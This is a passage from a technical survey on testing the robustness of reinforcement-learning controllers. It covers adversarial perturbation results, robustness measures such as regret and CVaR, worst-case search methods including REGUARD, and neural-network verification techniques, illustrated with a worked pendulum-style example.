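Much of the research on robust controllers trains them against small adversarial changes to an input image, with a limit on the size of the change. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested whether this training also protects against more natural changes. The controllers played Atari games from screen images. One came from ordinary training, one from SA-DDQN, the method of Zhang and colleagues for this type of controller, and one from RADIAL, another adversarial training method. Korkmaz measured the damage as

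I = (clean score − disturbed score)/(clean score − minimum score),

so that 0 means no damage and 1 means total collapse. The results for the game BankHeist were:

| Change to the image | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
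| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

The changes were small, with a rotation of 1.4 degrees and a shift of one pixel in each direction. Adversarial training gave almost no protection against them, except for SA-DDQN against blur. Nearly all the scores also collapsed in Pong, the other game in this comparison.

Korkmaz makes the stronger claim that ordinary training produces more robust controllers than adversarial training, based on separate tests that varied the strength of one change at a time. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness made an adversarially trained controller's performance collapse but hardly affected the ordinary one. The table doesn't show this pattern, and its one large difference favours SA-DDQN. This evidence doesn't justify calling either kind of training more robust in general, but it does show that resistance to small adversarial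 changes need not extend to natural ones.

Korkmaz explains the result in terms of spatial frequency. Adversarial changes mostly add fine detail to the image, so training against them leaves a controller vulnerable to changes in broad features such as brightness. This fits the brightness tests, but it doesn't explain why SA-DDQN withstood blur in BankHeist and RADIAL did not.

Later studies agree that robustness to one kind of disturbance carries over only partly to others. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that recent defences look strong because the usual size-limited attacks barely alter what an image means. The paper's attack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to change that meaning, and it broke the defences tested.

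In the simulated kitchen, Wang and Liu compared RADIAL with ordinary self-play training given extra training time. RADIAL scored higher in four of six kitchen layouts with up to three random object changes, but lower in all six with no changes. Under random changes, training from varied starting kitchens beat RADIAL in every layout, scoring 151 to 243 against RADIAL's 40 to 139. This is unsurprising, since that training included the kind of change used in the test.

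The broadest comparison is by Chen and colleagues, who tested 14 robust and 6 standard training methods under 220 disturbance settings. The robust methods scored higher on average, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the strongest. Methods did not reliably do best under the disturbance they were designed for. For example, one method trained against false observations led the online methods under disturbed actions as well as disturbed observations. When several disturbances acted together, the two strongest methods fell below half their undisturbed scores.

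Chen and colleagues also tested a robot controller that takes camera images and written instructions. Strong blur cut its performance to 33% of normal, while a brightness change that altered the images about seven times as much barely reduced it. The size of a change to the input is therefore a poor guide to how much it reduces performance. All of these comparisons report average scores under each disturbance, so worst-case scores may be lower.

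### Measures and the questions they answer

To compare the measures, we add a second controller to the running example, which we call the cautious controller. It also computes −0.7x, but it limits its push to 0.9 even though the motor can deliver 1. Its tipping point is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so it fails from about 11% of the starts in [−5.05, 5.05], compared with 1% for the original.

| Measure | Question | Original | Cautious |
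|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | What do many ordinary runs earn on average? | 49.8 | 46.6 |
| Gap | How far below the average can a run fall? | 23.8 | 33.6 |
| Largest loss from pushes of up to 0.05 | How much harm can the disturbance add? | 33 | 32 |
| Largest regret | How much achievable return does the controller miss? | 0 | 36 |
| Violation rate | How much of the region breaks a stated rule? | 3.6% | 3.6% |
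| Conditional value at risk, 1% | What do the worst 1% of runs earn on average? | 31.4 | 13.3 |

The gap in the table covers all starts, but an evaluator can also take both the average and the worst case within a smaller region. On [4.95, 5.05] the original controller averages 40.6 and its worst return is 26, so the gap within the region is 14.6. With no disturbance, such a gap cannot be negative. It also does not measure how good the average is, since a controller that fails equally badly everywhere has a gap of zero.

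The loss caused by disturbance compares two runs from the same start:

L(s₀) = G(s₀, 0) − inf G(s₀, w), over all w in D.

The original controller loses the most when it starts at x = 5, where the worst push lowers its return from 50 to 17. Starting at 5.05, it loses only 10, because that run fails even without the push. The cautious controller's largest loss is almost the same, since the push moves both controllers' tipping points by 0.25. The cautious controller also fails from many more starting points when there is no push, which this measure doesn't capture. The robustness condition of Yang and colleagues limits the average of this loss.

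The violation rate is the share of a region's volume in which the controller's action breaks a stated rule. Suppose the rule for states between 1 and 5 requires a push of at least 0.8 towards the centre. Both controllers break it between x = 1 and x = 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.143, which is 3.6% of the region. But the original controller never fails on undisturbed runs that start there. The rate describes single actions, and it counts every part of the region equally, however rarely the machine goes there. Computing it requires checking the network's output across the whole region.

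Rules can still capture something that the return leaves out. In a simulated task of opening a drawer, Chen and colleagues found two controllers that both scored 99.6%. One stayed within its limit on joint strain in 84% of runs and the other in none. (These are shares of runs, whereas a violation rate is a share of volume.)

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share α of runs. A definition that also handles ties is

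CVaR_α = max over c of {c − E[max(c − G, 0)]/α}.

At α = 100%, CVaR equals the average return, and as α shrinks it moves towards the worst case. For the original controller, it is 49.8 at 100%, 48.1 at 10%, 31.4 at 1% and 26 at 0.1%. A start with zero probability, such as the pendulum hanging perfectly still, has no effect on CVaR at any α. But CVaR depends on the starting distribution, so averaging can hide a rare group of failures if α is too large. Estimating it also takes many test runs, because only a share α of them falls in the tail.

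### Regret and what is achievable

Regret separates failures that a better controller could avoid from those that none could. For a start s₀ and a disturbance d, it is

regret(s₀, d) = max over π' in Π of G_{π'}(s₀, d) − G_π(s₀, d),

where Π is the set of controllers that serve as the reference. In the running example, let Π contain every controller whose push stays within the motor's limit of 1.

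From x = 5.05 the original controller scores only 26, but its regret is zero because it already applies a full push at every step, which keeps the state as low as possible. From any start between −5 and 5 it scores the maximum of 50, so its regret is zero everywhere, even though the gap is 23.8.

The cautious controller fails from x = 4.8, where the original scores 50. Its state follows 4.5 + 0.3 × 1.2^t, which is 9.12 at step 15 and 10.05 at step 16. It collects 16 rewards, counting the one at the start, so its regret is 50 − 16 = 34. The motor has enough force to prevent this failure.

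The start with the lowest return need not have the highest regret. The cautious controller's lowest return is 13, at x = 5.05, where the best possible return is 26 and the regret is 13. Its highest regret is 36, at x = 5, where it returns 14 out of a possible 50. A search for low returns can therefore end at starts where no controller can do well, which is why the study of network controllers searches for high regret instead.

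Regret is hard to measure because it requires a reference for what is achievable. The running example is simple enough that we know the best possible return, but for most systems nobody does. The network study uses the best of several established algorithms in each scenario. If a better controller exists outside that set, the measured regret is too low. For example, if we judged the cautious controller from 4.8 against a controller limited to 0.95, which also fails and scores 26, the measured regret would be 10 instead of 34.

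The choice of Π also determines what counts as avoidable. If Π included controllers with a stronger motor, limited to 1.1, the tipping point would move to 5.5, and the original controller's regret for a start at 5.05 would rise from 0 to 24. An engineer choosing a motor might want this comparison, but one who can only retrain the network would not.

A reference chosen separately for each scenario can also set a standard that no single controller meets. In Grand-Clément's example, action 1 either always leads to the good state or never does, and the policy must be chosen without knowing which. A policy that takes action 1 with a fixed probability q earns a fraction q of the maximum in one case and 1 − q in the other. The reference earns the maximum in both, so for any q the policy's regret is at least half the maximum in at least one case.

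## Searching for the worst case

A search tries many starts and disturbances and keeps the run with the lowest return. The true worst-case return can't be higher than that, but it may be lower. If a search finds no bad run, there may still be bad runs among those it didn't try. *D4+* (2025), a paper on dangerous driving manoeuvres, calls this kind of search falsification. Falsification needs only one counterexample to a stated property, whereas verification has to show that the property holds for every allowed start and input.

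If the system is random even when the starting state and disturbance are fixed, one low return doesn't show that the expected return is low. The lowest of many noisy scores is usually partly bad luck, so the evaluator has to repeat the same starting state and disturbance with fresh random numbers and average the results.

### Random, gradient and evolutionary search

Random sampling is the simplest search. If a fraction p of starts fail, about 3/p runs give a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them. In the running example, that means about 300 runs to find a failing start and about 2,400 to find one that scores 26.

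Gradient search uses derivatives to choose each new test point. If the controller and the simulator are both differentiable, the chain rule gives the derivative of the return with respect to the start and to each disturbance. The search repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the return. If a step leaves the allowed region, the search moves back to the nearest allowed point before continuing.

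In the running example this doesn't work directly, because the return counts steps. Moving the start from 4 to 4.1 leaves the return at 50, so the derivative is zero. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) predicts the same problem for systems with discrete dynamics, where the score is flat. We can avoid this by instead maximising the peak deviation, which is the highest |x| during the run. From x = 4 the peak is 4, and moving the start outwards by 0.1 raises it by 0.1. The search therefore continues past the tipping point to the edge of the region at 5.05, where the return is 26.

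Many simulators don't provide derivatives. One substitute is a learned model of the system's motion, an approach that *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) traces to a 2019 attack by Weng and coauthors. Another is the critic, a network that many training algorithms fit alongside the controller to predict the remaining return. The attack in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shifts the observation a limited distance in the direction that makes the controller choose an action for which the critic predicts a lower return. Because the learned model or critic may be wrong, the evaluator has to replay the result in the real simulator.

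Derivatives also help little over long chaotic runs, such as those of Young and Pugeault's simulated walkers, because each derivative holds only very close to the starting state.

Evolutionary search, such as the CMA-ES search that found the low pendulum returns, needs only the score of each run, so it works even when the score jumps or has no derivative. But it needs differences between scores to choose its next batch. In the running example, a first batch of 20 random starts has an 82% chance of containing no failing start. If none fails, all 20 score 50, and the next batch is no better than a random one. Using peak deviation as the score solves this problem too.

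Simulation time usually limits such searches. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) reduces this time by extending partial runs step by step instead of simulating every candidate from the beginning.

### Learning from weaker controllers

Sometimes the only score is whether a run ended in catastrophe. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gave an early account of how to search for failures in this case. The two simulated tasks were driving a car, where any collision with a wall counted as a failure, and keeping a humanoid robot standing, where a fall did. The typical humanoid controller fell once in 110,000 runs, so a search on that controller alone had almost no failures to learn from.

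Their solution was to learn from earlier versions of the same controller, which fail more often. For each training run, they recorded the start, the stage of training and whether the run failed. They then trained a network f to predict the probability of failure from the start and the stage. To search, they drew a batch of random starts, ran the controller only from the start with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until a run failed. A prediction takes much less computation than a simulated run, so the batch can be large.

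The figures below are medians over five controllers per task.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs needed to find a failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Guided runs needed | 5 | 33 |
| Time for random search | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time for guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

A 95% chance of seeing even one humanoid failure would take more than 300,000 random runs, more than the controller's whole training.

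The cautious controller in the running example can serve as the weaker version. It fails from 11% of starts, all of them far from the centre, so a predictor can learn from it that risk rises with |x|. If we draw 100 starts and run the original controller only from the one furthest from the centre, it fails 63% of the time, compared with 1% from a random start.

The method assumes that the weaker versions fail in ways similar to the final controller. If the final controller had a new fault near x = 1, this predictor would steer the search away from it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random search in parallel, which limits the slowdown to a factor of two if the predictor is poor. They also tried rerunning the starts that had caused failures in training, which was often much faster than random search. But one humanoid controller had learned to handle all of those starts and still failed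 from others.

They used the same predictor, f, to estimate how often a controller fails. They ran a random start X with probability f(X)^α, where α is a tuning constant, and weighted each failure by 1/f(X)^α to correct for the uneven sampling. As long as f stays above zero, a bad predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. To come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, the method needed 750 driving runs, compared with 11,000 for random testing, and 15,000 humanoid runs, compared with 510,000. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions.

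### The adversary's decision problem

A disturbance that changes at every step is a long sequence of choices, and each choice affects what later ones can achieve. In the running example, suppose an adversary controls the push w and the run starts at x = 4.9. No single push changes the next reward, so an adversary that looks only one step ahead gains nothing by pushing. An adversary that considers the whole run pushes outwards at every step and lowers the return from 50 to 20.

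Reinforcement learning is designed for choices of this kind, and it applies here because the adversary faces a Markov decision process of its own. Take an adversary that shows the controller a false state ŝ from the allowed set B(s). The controller is fixed, so we can treat it as part of the environment. The adversary's state is the true state s, its action is the choice of ŝ, and its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. The next state s' has probability

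p̂(s'|s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a|ŝ) p(s'|s, a).

This depends only on s and ŝ, as a Markov decision process requires. A large penalty for any ŝ outside B(s) keeps the adversary within its limits. The best policy in this new process is the strongest adversary against the controller. (The controller must have no memory, or its memory has to be part of the state. If the run has a fixed length, so does the step number.)

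Zhang and colleagues say that finding this adversary isn't difficult when the controller is fixed. Finding the best controller against a fixed adversary is harder, because the controller sees only false states and may need to remember past ones.

Other papers construct the adversary differently. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), the adversary chooses the controller's action probabilities from those that an allowed false state could produce. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) replaces the adversary's reward with a separate safety cost and proves that a deterministic optimal adversary exists.

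### Learned adversaries in practice

For large systems, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* turns this result into an attack. A second network, the adversary, proposes a change to each observation, and the program clips the change to the allowed size. The controller acts on the altered observation, the adversary receives the negative of the controller's reward, and a standard algorithm updates the adversary. The attacker has to run the controller but doesn't need access to its internals.

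The 2021 results for four simulated robots, each with an ordinary controller trained by PPO, are averages over 50 runs:

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in action | Strongest earlier attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
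| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

On Ant, a four-legged robot, random noise barely lowers the return, but a learned adversary with the same limit on how much it can change each observation makes the robot walk backwards. A test with random sensor noise can therefore be a poor guide to the worst case. These results are still averages over starting states, so the return from the worst starting state would be even lower.

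More recent controllers have the same weakness. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) tested each of its controllers against eight attacks. An ordinary HalfCheetah controller trained with SAC had an average score of 10,985 without an attack. The strongest attack without a learned adversary lowered this to 3,288, and the strongest learned adversary lowered it to −51.

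Wang and Liu search over the starting states of a simulated kitchen without running every altered version. They record ordinary runs and use derivatives to estimate how much each added object would reduce the probability of the actions the controller originally took. They score each change separately and combine the ones with the largest estimated effects. This takes little computation, but it assumes that the effects add up and that the cooks otherwise follow the same path. The method also looks for changed actions, which may not lower the return, so the evaluator has to run the resulting kitchens to measure any drop.

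### REGUARD: searching for avoidable failures

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* describes REGUARD, a system by Hongyu Hè, Minhao Jin and Maria Apostolaki. REGUARD searches for high regret rather than low return, because a low return may be unavoidable. The paper applies it to three learned controllers. Pensieve chooses the quality of the next piece of a streamed video, Sage sets how fast a computer sends data, and Park assigns jobs to servers.

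REGUARD searches at two levels. At the outer level, a reinforcement learning agent builds a scenario step by step. For Pensieve it chooses the bandwidth, for Sage it can choose bandwidth, loss and delay, and for Park it chooses the arrival time and size of each job. At the inner level, REGUARD runs established algorithms under the same conditions and uses the best result as the reference. The outer agent's reward is the reference's return minus the controller's return.

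Sage's references are the conventional algorithms BBR, Cubic and NewReno. Each runs in its own emulated network, and all the networks change at the same moment. Park's references are three simple rules: send the job to the server that will finish it soonest, the one with the shortest queue, or the fastest one. Pensieve's reference tries every sequence of quality levels over a short window, using the window's actual future bandwidth. No deployed controller knows the future bandwidth, so some of Pensieve's measured regret may be unavoidable in practice.

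The paper's guarantee compares the scenario that the search returns, ẽ, with the true worst scenario, e*. Let R(e) be the true regret relative to the best controller in the reference class Π, and let R̂(e) be the regret measured against the algorithms REGUARD actually runs. Two errors separate them. The search error ε is how far R̂(ẽ) may fall below the highest possible R̂. The reference error δ(e) is how far the reference may fall below the best controller in Π in scenario e. Then

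R(ẽ) ≥ R̂(ẽ) ≥ R̂(e*) − ε ≥ R(e*) − δ(e*) − ε.

The first step holds because a weaker reference can only make the regret look smaller. The second uses the search error, and the third uses the reference error. The proof assumes that the set of scenarios contains a worst one, that all returns are finite, and that both error limits hold. The paper says it doesn't prove that its outer search meets any particular ε. In practice, an evaluator can rely on the first inequality, which makes the measured regret a lower bound on the true worst regret, but the gap between the two remains unknown.

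The running example shows how loose the full guarantee can be. Suppose we compare the cautious controller with a reference whose push never exceeds 0.95. The highest measured regret is 33, at x = 4.75, and a perfect search returns this start. The highest true regret is 36, at x = 5, but the reference scores only 17 out of a possible 50 there, so the reference error is 33. The theorem therefore guarantees a regret of only 36 − 33 = 3, although the search has already found a measured regret of 33.

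The average gaps were:

| Scenarios | Pensieve (log scale) | Sage | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 1.09 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Strongest rival search | 4.00 | 40.7% | 7.1% |
| REGUARD | 4.84 | 63.8% | 43.5% |

The paper's summary reports losses of 43–64% for all three controllers, but that range matches only Sage and Park. The paper gives Pensieve's gap only as a logarithm. Park's figure is for completion time and reaches 204% in one case, so it is not a share of achievable performance. REGUARD finds gaps 1.6 to 7 times as large as those found by the best competing method.

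For Pensieve and Sage, the strongest alternative to REGUARD was plain random sampling, which did better than three other methods. Indago follows the gradients of a learned failure predictor, Genet looks for large gaps to a single baseline, and a method by Gilad and coauthors looks for poor performance. The comparison favours REGUARD somewhat, because it scores every method by the quantity that REGUARD maximises.

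The scenarios also reveal specific faults. Park sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, compared with 6% on ordinary data, although at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time. When bandwidth fell suddenly from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut the amount of data in transit and took 9.15 seconds to regain half its previous level, compared with 0.05 seconds for BBR.

### Repairing the failures

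REGUARD compares the controller's actions with the reference's in the bad scenarios and turns the differences into short rules. For example, one rule makes Sage send faster when losses are low but its recent sending rates are among the lowest seen in normal operation. When no rule applies, the controller acts as before.

On scenarios kept out of rule learning, these rules removed 85% of the worst gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park in one round. They also slightly reduced the gaps on ordinary data. They transferred unevenly to scenarios from other searches, removing over 90% of the gap for Sage in two cases but only 22% for Pensieve on Indago's scenarios.

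A new search against the repaired controller is a harder test. For Sage, it found a gap of 15.3% after one round of rules and 3.8% after three. Park's gap fell from 33.5% to 2.4% over three rounds (this test started below the 43.5% in the table). Pensieve's fell from 4.84 to 1.24 on the log scale. The searches may still have missed a worse scenario.

Fine-tuning, which continues the controller's training on the bad scenarios, only partly restored Sage's performance in a scenario where it had lost 94% of the achievable throughput. Retraining methods also worsened performance on ordinary data, widening the gap by up to 24% for Pensieve and 81% for Park, and making it about 15 times as large for Sage.

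### How a search can mislead

A search can stop at a local optimum, a point that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. Suppose the region in the running example is [−5.05, 5.5]. A gradient search for peak deviation that starts at −4 moves left and stops at −5.05, with a return of 26. The true worst case is a return of 13, at 5.5. The usual sign of a local optimum is that searches from different starting points end at different returns.

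Learned adversaries can also miss the worst case. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, one Walker2d controller had an average return of about 4,000 against adversaries trained with PPO, but under 300 against adversaries trained with SAC. On Hopper, the ordinary PPO controller did worse against the PPO-trained adversaries than against the SAC-trained ones. In a few cases, a simple gradient attack lowered the return more than any learned adversary did. An evaluator should therefore use several methods with many restarts and report the lowest return from any of them.

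When the search budget is too small, the lowest return often keeps falling as the number of runs grows. But a steady lowest return doesn't prove that the budget is large enough. If a humanoid controller fails once in 110,000 runs, 10,000 random runs will find no failure 91% of the time, and the lowest return will look stable. Running the same search on a controller with a known rare failure is a useful check. If the search misses that failure, a clean result on the real controller is only weak evidence that it is safe from rare failures. The report should state the number of runs in any case.

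Physically impossible perturbations make a controller look worse than it is. A tester can recognize them when nobody can reproduce the failure through causes that exist in the real system. The remedy is to search over those causes, as REGUARD does with link conditions and Wang and Liu do with objects that a cook could have put down. The limits on those causes still have to be chosen carefully. In one of Pensieve's bad scenarios, the bandwidth drops to 0.001 megabits per second, at which one second of the lowest-quality video takes five minutes to download. Pensieve is clearly wrong to choose the highest quality there, but an operator may not care about a connection that is useless anyway.

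A search tuned to one controller can also make another look safe. The cautious controller fails when started at x = 4.8 and the original doesn't, but the original may still fail from other starts. To compare controllers fairly, the evaluator needs to run a separate search against each one with the same budget, and search again after every repair or retraining.

The same attack can be weaker against one controller than another. Attacks that use the controller's own critic depend on how accurately that critic predicts returns. In the 2021 tests, one such attack raised the average return of an Ant controller trained for robustness from 4,292 to 4,805. A result like this suggests that the attack is weak, so the evaluator should try one that doesn't rely on the critic before calling the controller robust.

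## Checking the network's actions across a region

Unlike a search, a proof can cover every state in a region at once. The easiest statements to prove concern the network alone, for example that its action obeys a given rule for every state in a box. A verification tool looks for a state in the box that breaks the rule. It either finds such a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

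### Interval propagation

Interval propagation sends an interval of inputs through the network instead of a single number. For example, to prove that the running controller pushes towards the centre for every x in [4, 6], we need to show that u < 0 across the interval, since x is positive there.

The hidden layer computes 0.7x + 1, which lies between 3.8 and 5.2, and 0.7x − 1, which lies between 1.8 and 3.2. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged as h₁ and h₂. The output is u = −h₁ + h₂ + 1. Its lower bound combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, and its upper bound does the reverse:

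−5.2 + 1.8 + 1 = −2.4 and −3.8 + 3.2 + 1 = 0.4.

So u lies in [−2.4, 0.4]. The true output is −1 everywhere on [4, 6], but the upper bound is above zero, so the statement remains unproved. The bounds are loose because h₁ reaches 5.2 only at x = 6 and h₂ falls to 1.8 only at x = 4, so no single state produces both values.

Now we split the interval at 5. On [4, 5], h₁ lies in [3.8, 4.5] and h₂ in [1.8, 2.5], so u lies in [−1.7, −0.3]. On [5, 6], h₁ lies in [4.5, 5.2] and h₂ in [2.5, 3.2], which again gives [−1.7, −0.3]. Both upper bounds are negative, which proves the statement for every state in [4, 6].

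Proving a stronger bound requires dividing the region into narrower pieces. In this example, the upper bound on the action over a piece of width d is −1 + 0.7d, so proving a push of at least 0.8 across the region takes seven equal pieces. As with any grid, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Controllers that choose from a list of actions usually compute a score for each action and take the action with the highest score. Checking a rule such as "never turn left here" therefore means comparing scores, and separate bounds on each score may not show whether the rule holds. Suppose two scores are x + 1 and x on [0, 5]. The first is always higher, yet their ranges, [1, 6] and [0, 5], overlap. The evaluator can split the interval into pieces narrower than 1, or subtract the two scores inside the output layer and bound the difference, which is 1 in this example.

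### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation passes formulas in the input x through the network instead of numbers. Everett describes one such method, CROWN, which bounds each output from below and above with linear functions of x that hold throughout the region. A linear function over a box reaches its minimum and maximum at corners, so computing the final numerical bounds takes almost no extra work.

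On [4, 6] both hidden units are on, so h₁ = 0.7x + 1 and h₂ = 0.7x − 1 exactly. The x terms cancel in the output, leaving u = −1 without any splitting.

The method has to approximate only where a ReLU switches inside the region. Suppose the unit's input z ranges from l to m, with l negative and m positive. The graph of ReLU over this range is a bent line. The straight line between its two ends lies above it, and any line through the origin with slope α between 0 and 1 lies below it:

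αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ m(z − l)/(m − l).

On [1, 3], for instance, the first unit of the running controller is always on, so u = −0.7x + h₂. The second unit switches between off and on because its input runs from −0.3 to 1.1. The upper line gives h₂ ≤ 0.55(x − 1), so u ≤ −0.15x − 0.55. On this region, that bound is at most −0.7, which is the true maximum of u. Interval propagation on the same region gives an upper bound of 0.4, which is not enough to establish the direction of the push.

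The lower bound depends on the slope. With α = 0 it is −2.1, and with α = 1 it is −1, the true minimum. An extension, α-CROWN, tunes such slopes by gradient ascent.

### Branch and bound, and exact solvers

Even the best slopes may not be enough on wider regions. Suppose we want to prove that u never exceeds 1 on [−3, 3], where both hidden units switch. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2.1, and linear relaxation with the best slope gives 1.29.

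We can split on the state of the first unit instead of cutting the interval at an arbitrary point. If that unit is off, x is at most −10/7, the second unit is off too, and u = 1. If it is on, x is at least −10/7, and the upper line for the second unit gives

u ≤ (11 − 14x)/31,

which is at most 1, reached at x = −10/7. The two cases together prove the statement.

Branch and bound starts by bounding the network's output over the whole region. If the bound is too loose, the program splits the problem into branches, discards those it can prove, and keeps splitting the rest until none remain or it finds a counterexample. Each split either fixes the state of a ReLU or divides the input region. If k ReLUs can switch state within the region, there can be 2^k branches, but good bounds eliminate many of them early. The choice of split also affects how much work remains. Everett describes a method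 that first samples some of the network's outputs, then stops refining any piece of the region whose bounds already lie within the sampled range, since that piece can't widen the result.

Exact solvers can take over the whole problem. For each switching unit, mixed-integer programming adds a variable b that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, with the conditions

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ mb, h ≤ z − l(1 − b).

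Setting b = 1 forces h = z, and b = 0 forces h = 0, so these conditions describe the ReLU exactly. A general-purpose solver then finds the true minimum and maximum of the output by branching on the b variables. Everett warns that solving often takes too long for networks of reasonable size.

### What current tools can handle

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, distinguish complete verifiers, which always determine whether a property holds if they run to the end, from incomplete ones, which may not. Interval propagation and linear relaxation without splitting are incomplete. Branch and bound and mixed-integer programming can be complete, but they need much more computation. They found that complete verification needed too much computation to give dependable results for some networks that classify small colour photographs and traffic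 signs. They add that current verifiers don't scale to the largest modern networks, which have billions of parameters.

An annual competition tracks the state of the art in neural network verification. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part in 2025. For the next round, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation on a graphics processor with branch and bound, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Each benchmark has a total time limit of six hours, which allows, for example, 100 questions at 3.6 minutes each. The benchmarks range from ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, to large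 image classifiers.

Many controllers are at the small end of this range. The robot controllers discussed below have two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, so the number of inputs and the width of the region are often bigger obstacles than network size.

Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its results, so a proof may not hold for the network as deployed. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its conditions exactly and put counterexamples whose output is off by up to 0.0001 in a separate class. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results for cases extremely close to the limit can still depend on the details of the computation. The statement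 u ≤ 1 on [−3, 3] is such a case, because the controller's output is exactly 1 on part of that region. An evaluator can avoid the problem by proving a slightly stricter property than the one required, if the controller satisfies it.

### Computing a violation rate

The violation rate measures the share of a region where a rule fails, which a single counterexample can't show. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, compute it by checking whether each piece of the region contains any input that breaks the rule and any that obeys it. The whole piece is safe if no input breaks the rule, and in violation if no input obeys it. If the piece contains both kinds of input, the algorithm halves it and repeats the checks.

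Splitting can measure how often the running controller breaks the earlier rule that it must push with at least 0.8 between x = 1 and x = 5. The controller breaks this rule below x = 8/7. The first five splits show a violation throughout [1, 1.125] and leave [1.125, 1.25] undecided, so the violation rate is between 3.1% and 6.3%. Three more splits narrow this to between 3.5% and 3.9% (the true value is 3.57%). With one input, only one undecided piece remains at any time. With n inputs, the boundary between safe and unsafe is a surface, and each halving of the pieces' width multiplies the number of pieces on it by roughly 2^(n−1).

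Each question is hard by itself, since deciding whether a ReLU network has any violating input is NP-complete. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Their proof builds a network whose violating inputs match the formula's solutions one to one, so a fast method for counting violations would also count solutions quickly.

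CountingProVe, an approximate method, produces a lower bound on the violation rate. It samples some violating inputs, cuts the region at their median, keeps one side at random, and repeats until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count. After s cuts, any given violating input remains with probability 1/2^s, so multiplying the remaining violating volume by 2^s gives the right answer on average, though a single estimate may be far off. To reduce the risk of overestimating, the algorithm divides each estimate by 2^β, for a chosen β above 0, and reports the lowest of t repetitions.

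The guarantee follows from Markov's inequality. The probability that a non-negative random quantity reaches k times its average is at most 1/k. Each reduced estimate is too high with probability at most 1/2^β, so all t of them are too high with probability at most 1/2^(βt). For β = 1 and t = 10, this bound is less than 1 in 1,000. The method still needs exact counts on the small pieces.

Plain sampling is far simpler. It draws states from the region, runs the network on each and reports the share of violations. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, compared this with a formal tool, ProVe, on three rules for a wheeled robot. The violation rates computed by ProVe averaged 76.53% over ten networks and took about 157 seconds. Sampling 10,000 states gave an average of 76.17%, an error of 0.47%, in 0.06 seconds. With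 100 samples, the error was 0.69%.

An evaluator should expect larger errors than these from one small sample. These errors are for an average over ten networks and three rules, while a single estimate from 100 independent samples at such a rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The rates in this comparison were also very high. Samples, like random test runs, can easily miss violations that fill only a tiny share of the region.

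### Safe rate and reward during training

In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) gave an early demonstration that rule violations and ordinary scores can diverge. For each of three tasks, they trained five controllers from different random seeds with Rainbow, a reinforcement learning algorithm for choosing from a list of actions. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. Throughout training, they measured the safe rate, which is the share of a rule's region in which the controller obeys the rule.

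| Task | Inputs | Actions | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 4: position and speed of the cart, angle and speed of the pole | Push left or right | Near the angle limit, push so as to bring the pole back upright |
| Navigation: drive a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to a target without a map | 21: 19 distance readings, heading and distance of the target | Turn left, go straight or turn right | With obstacles in front and close on one side, turn to the other side |
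| Robot arm: move to a target | 9: six joint angles, three target coordinates | Rotate one of six joints either way | Never rotate a joint past its limit |

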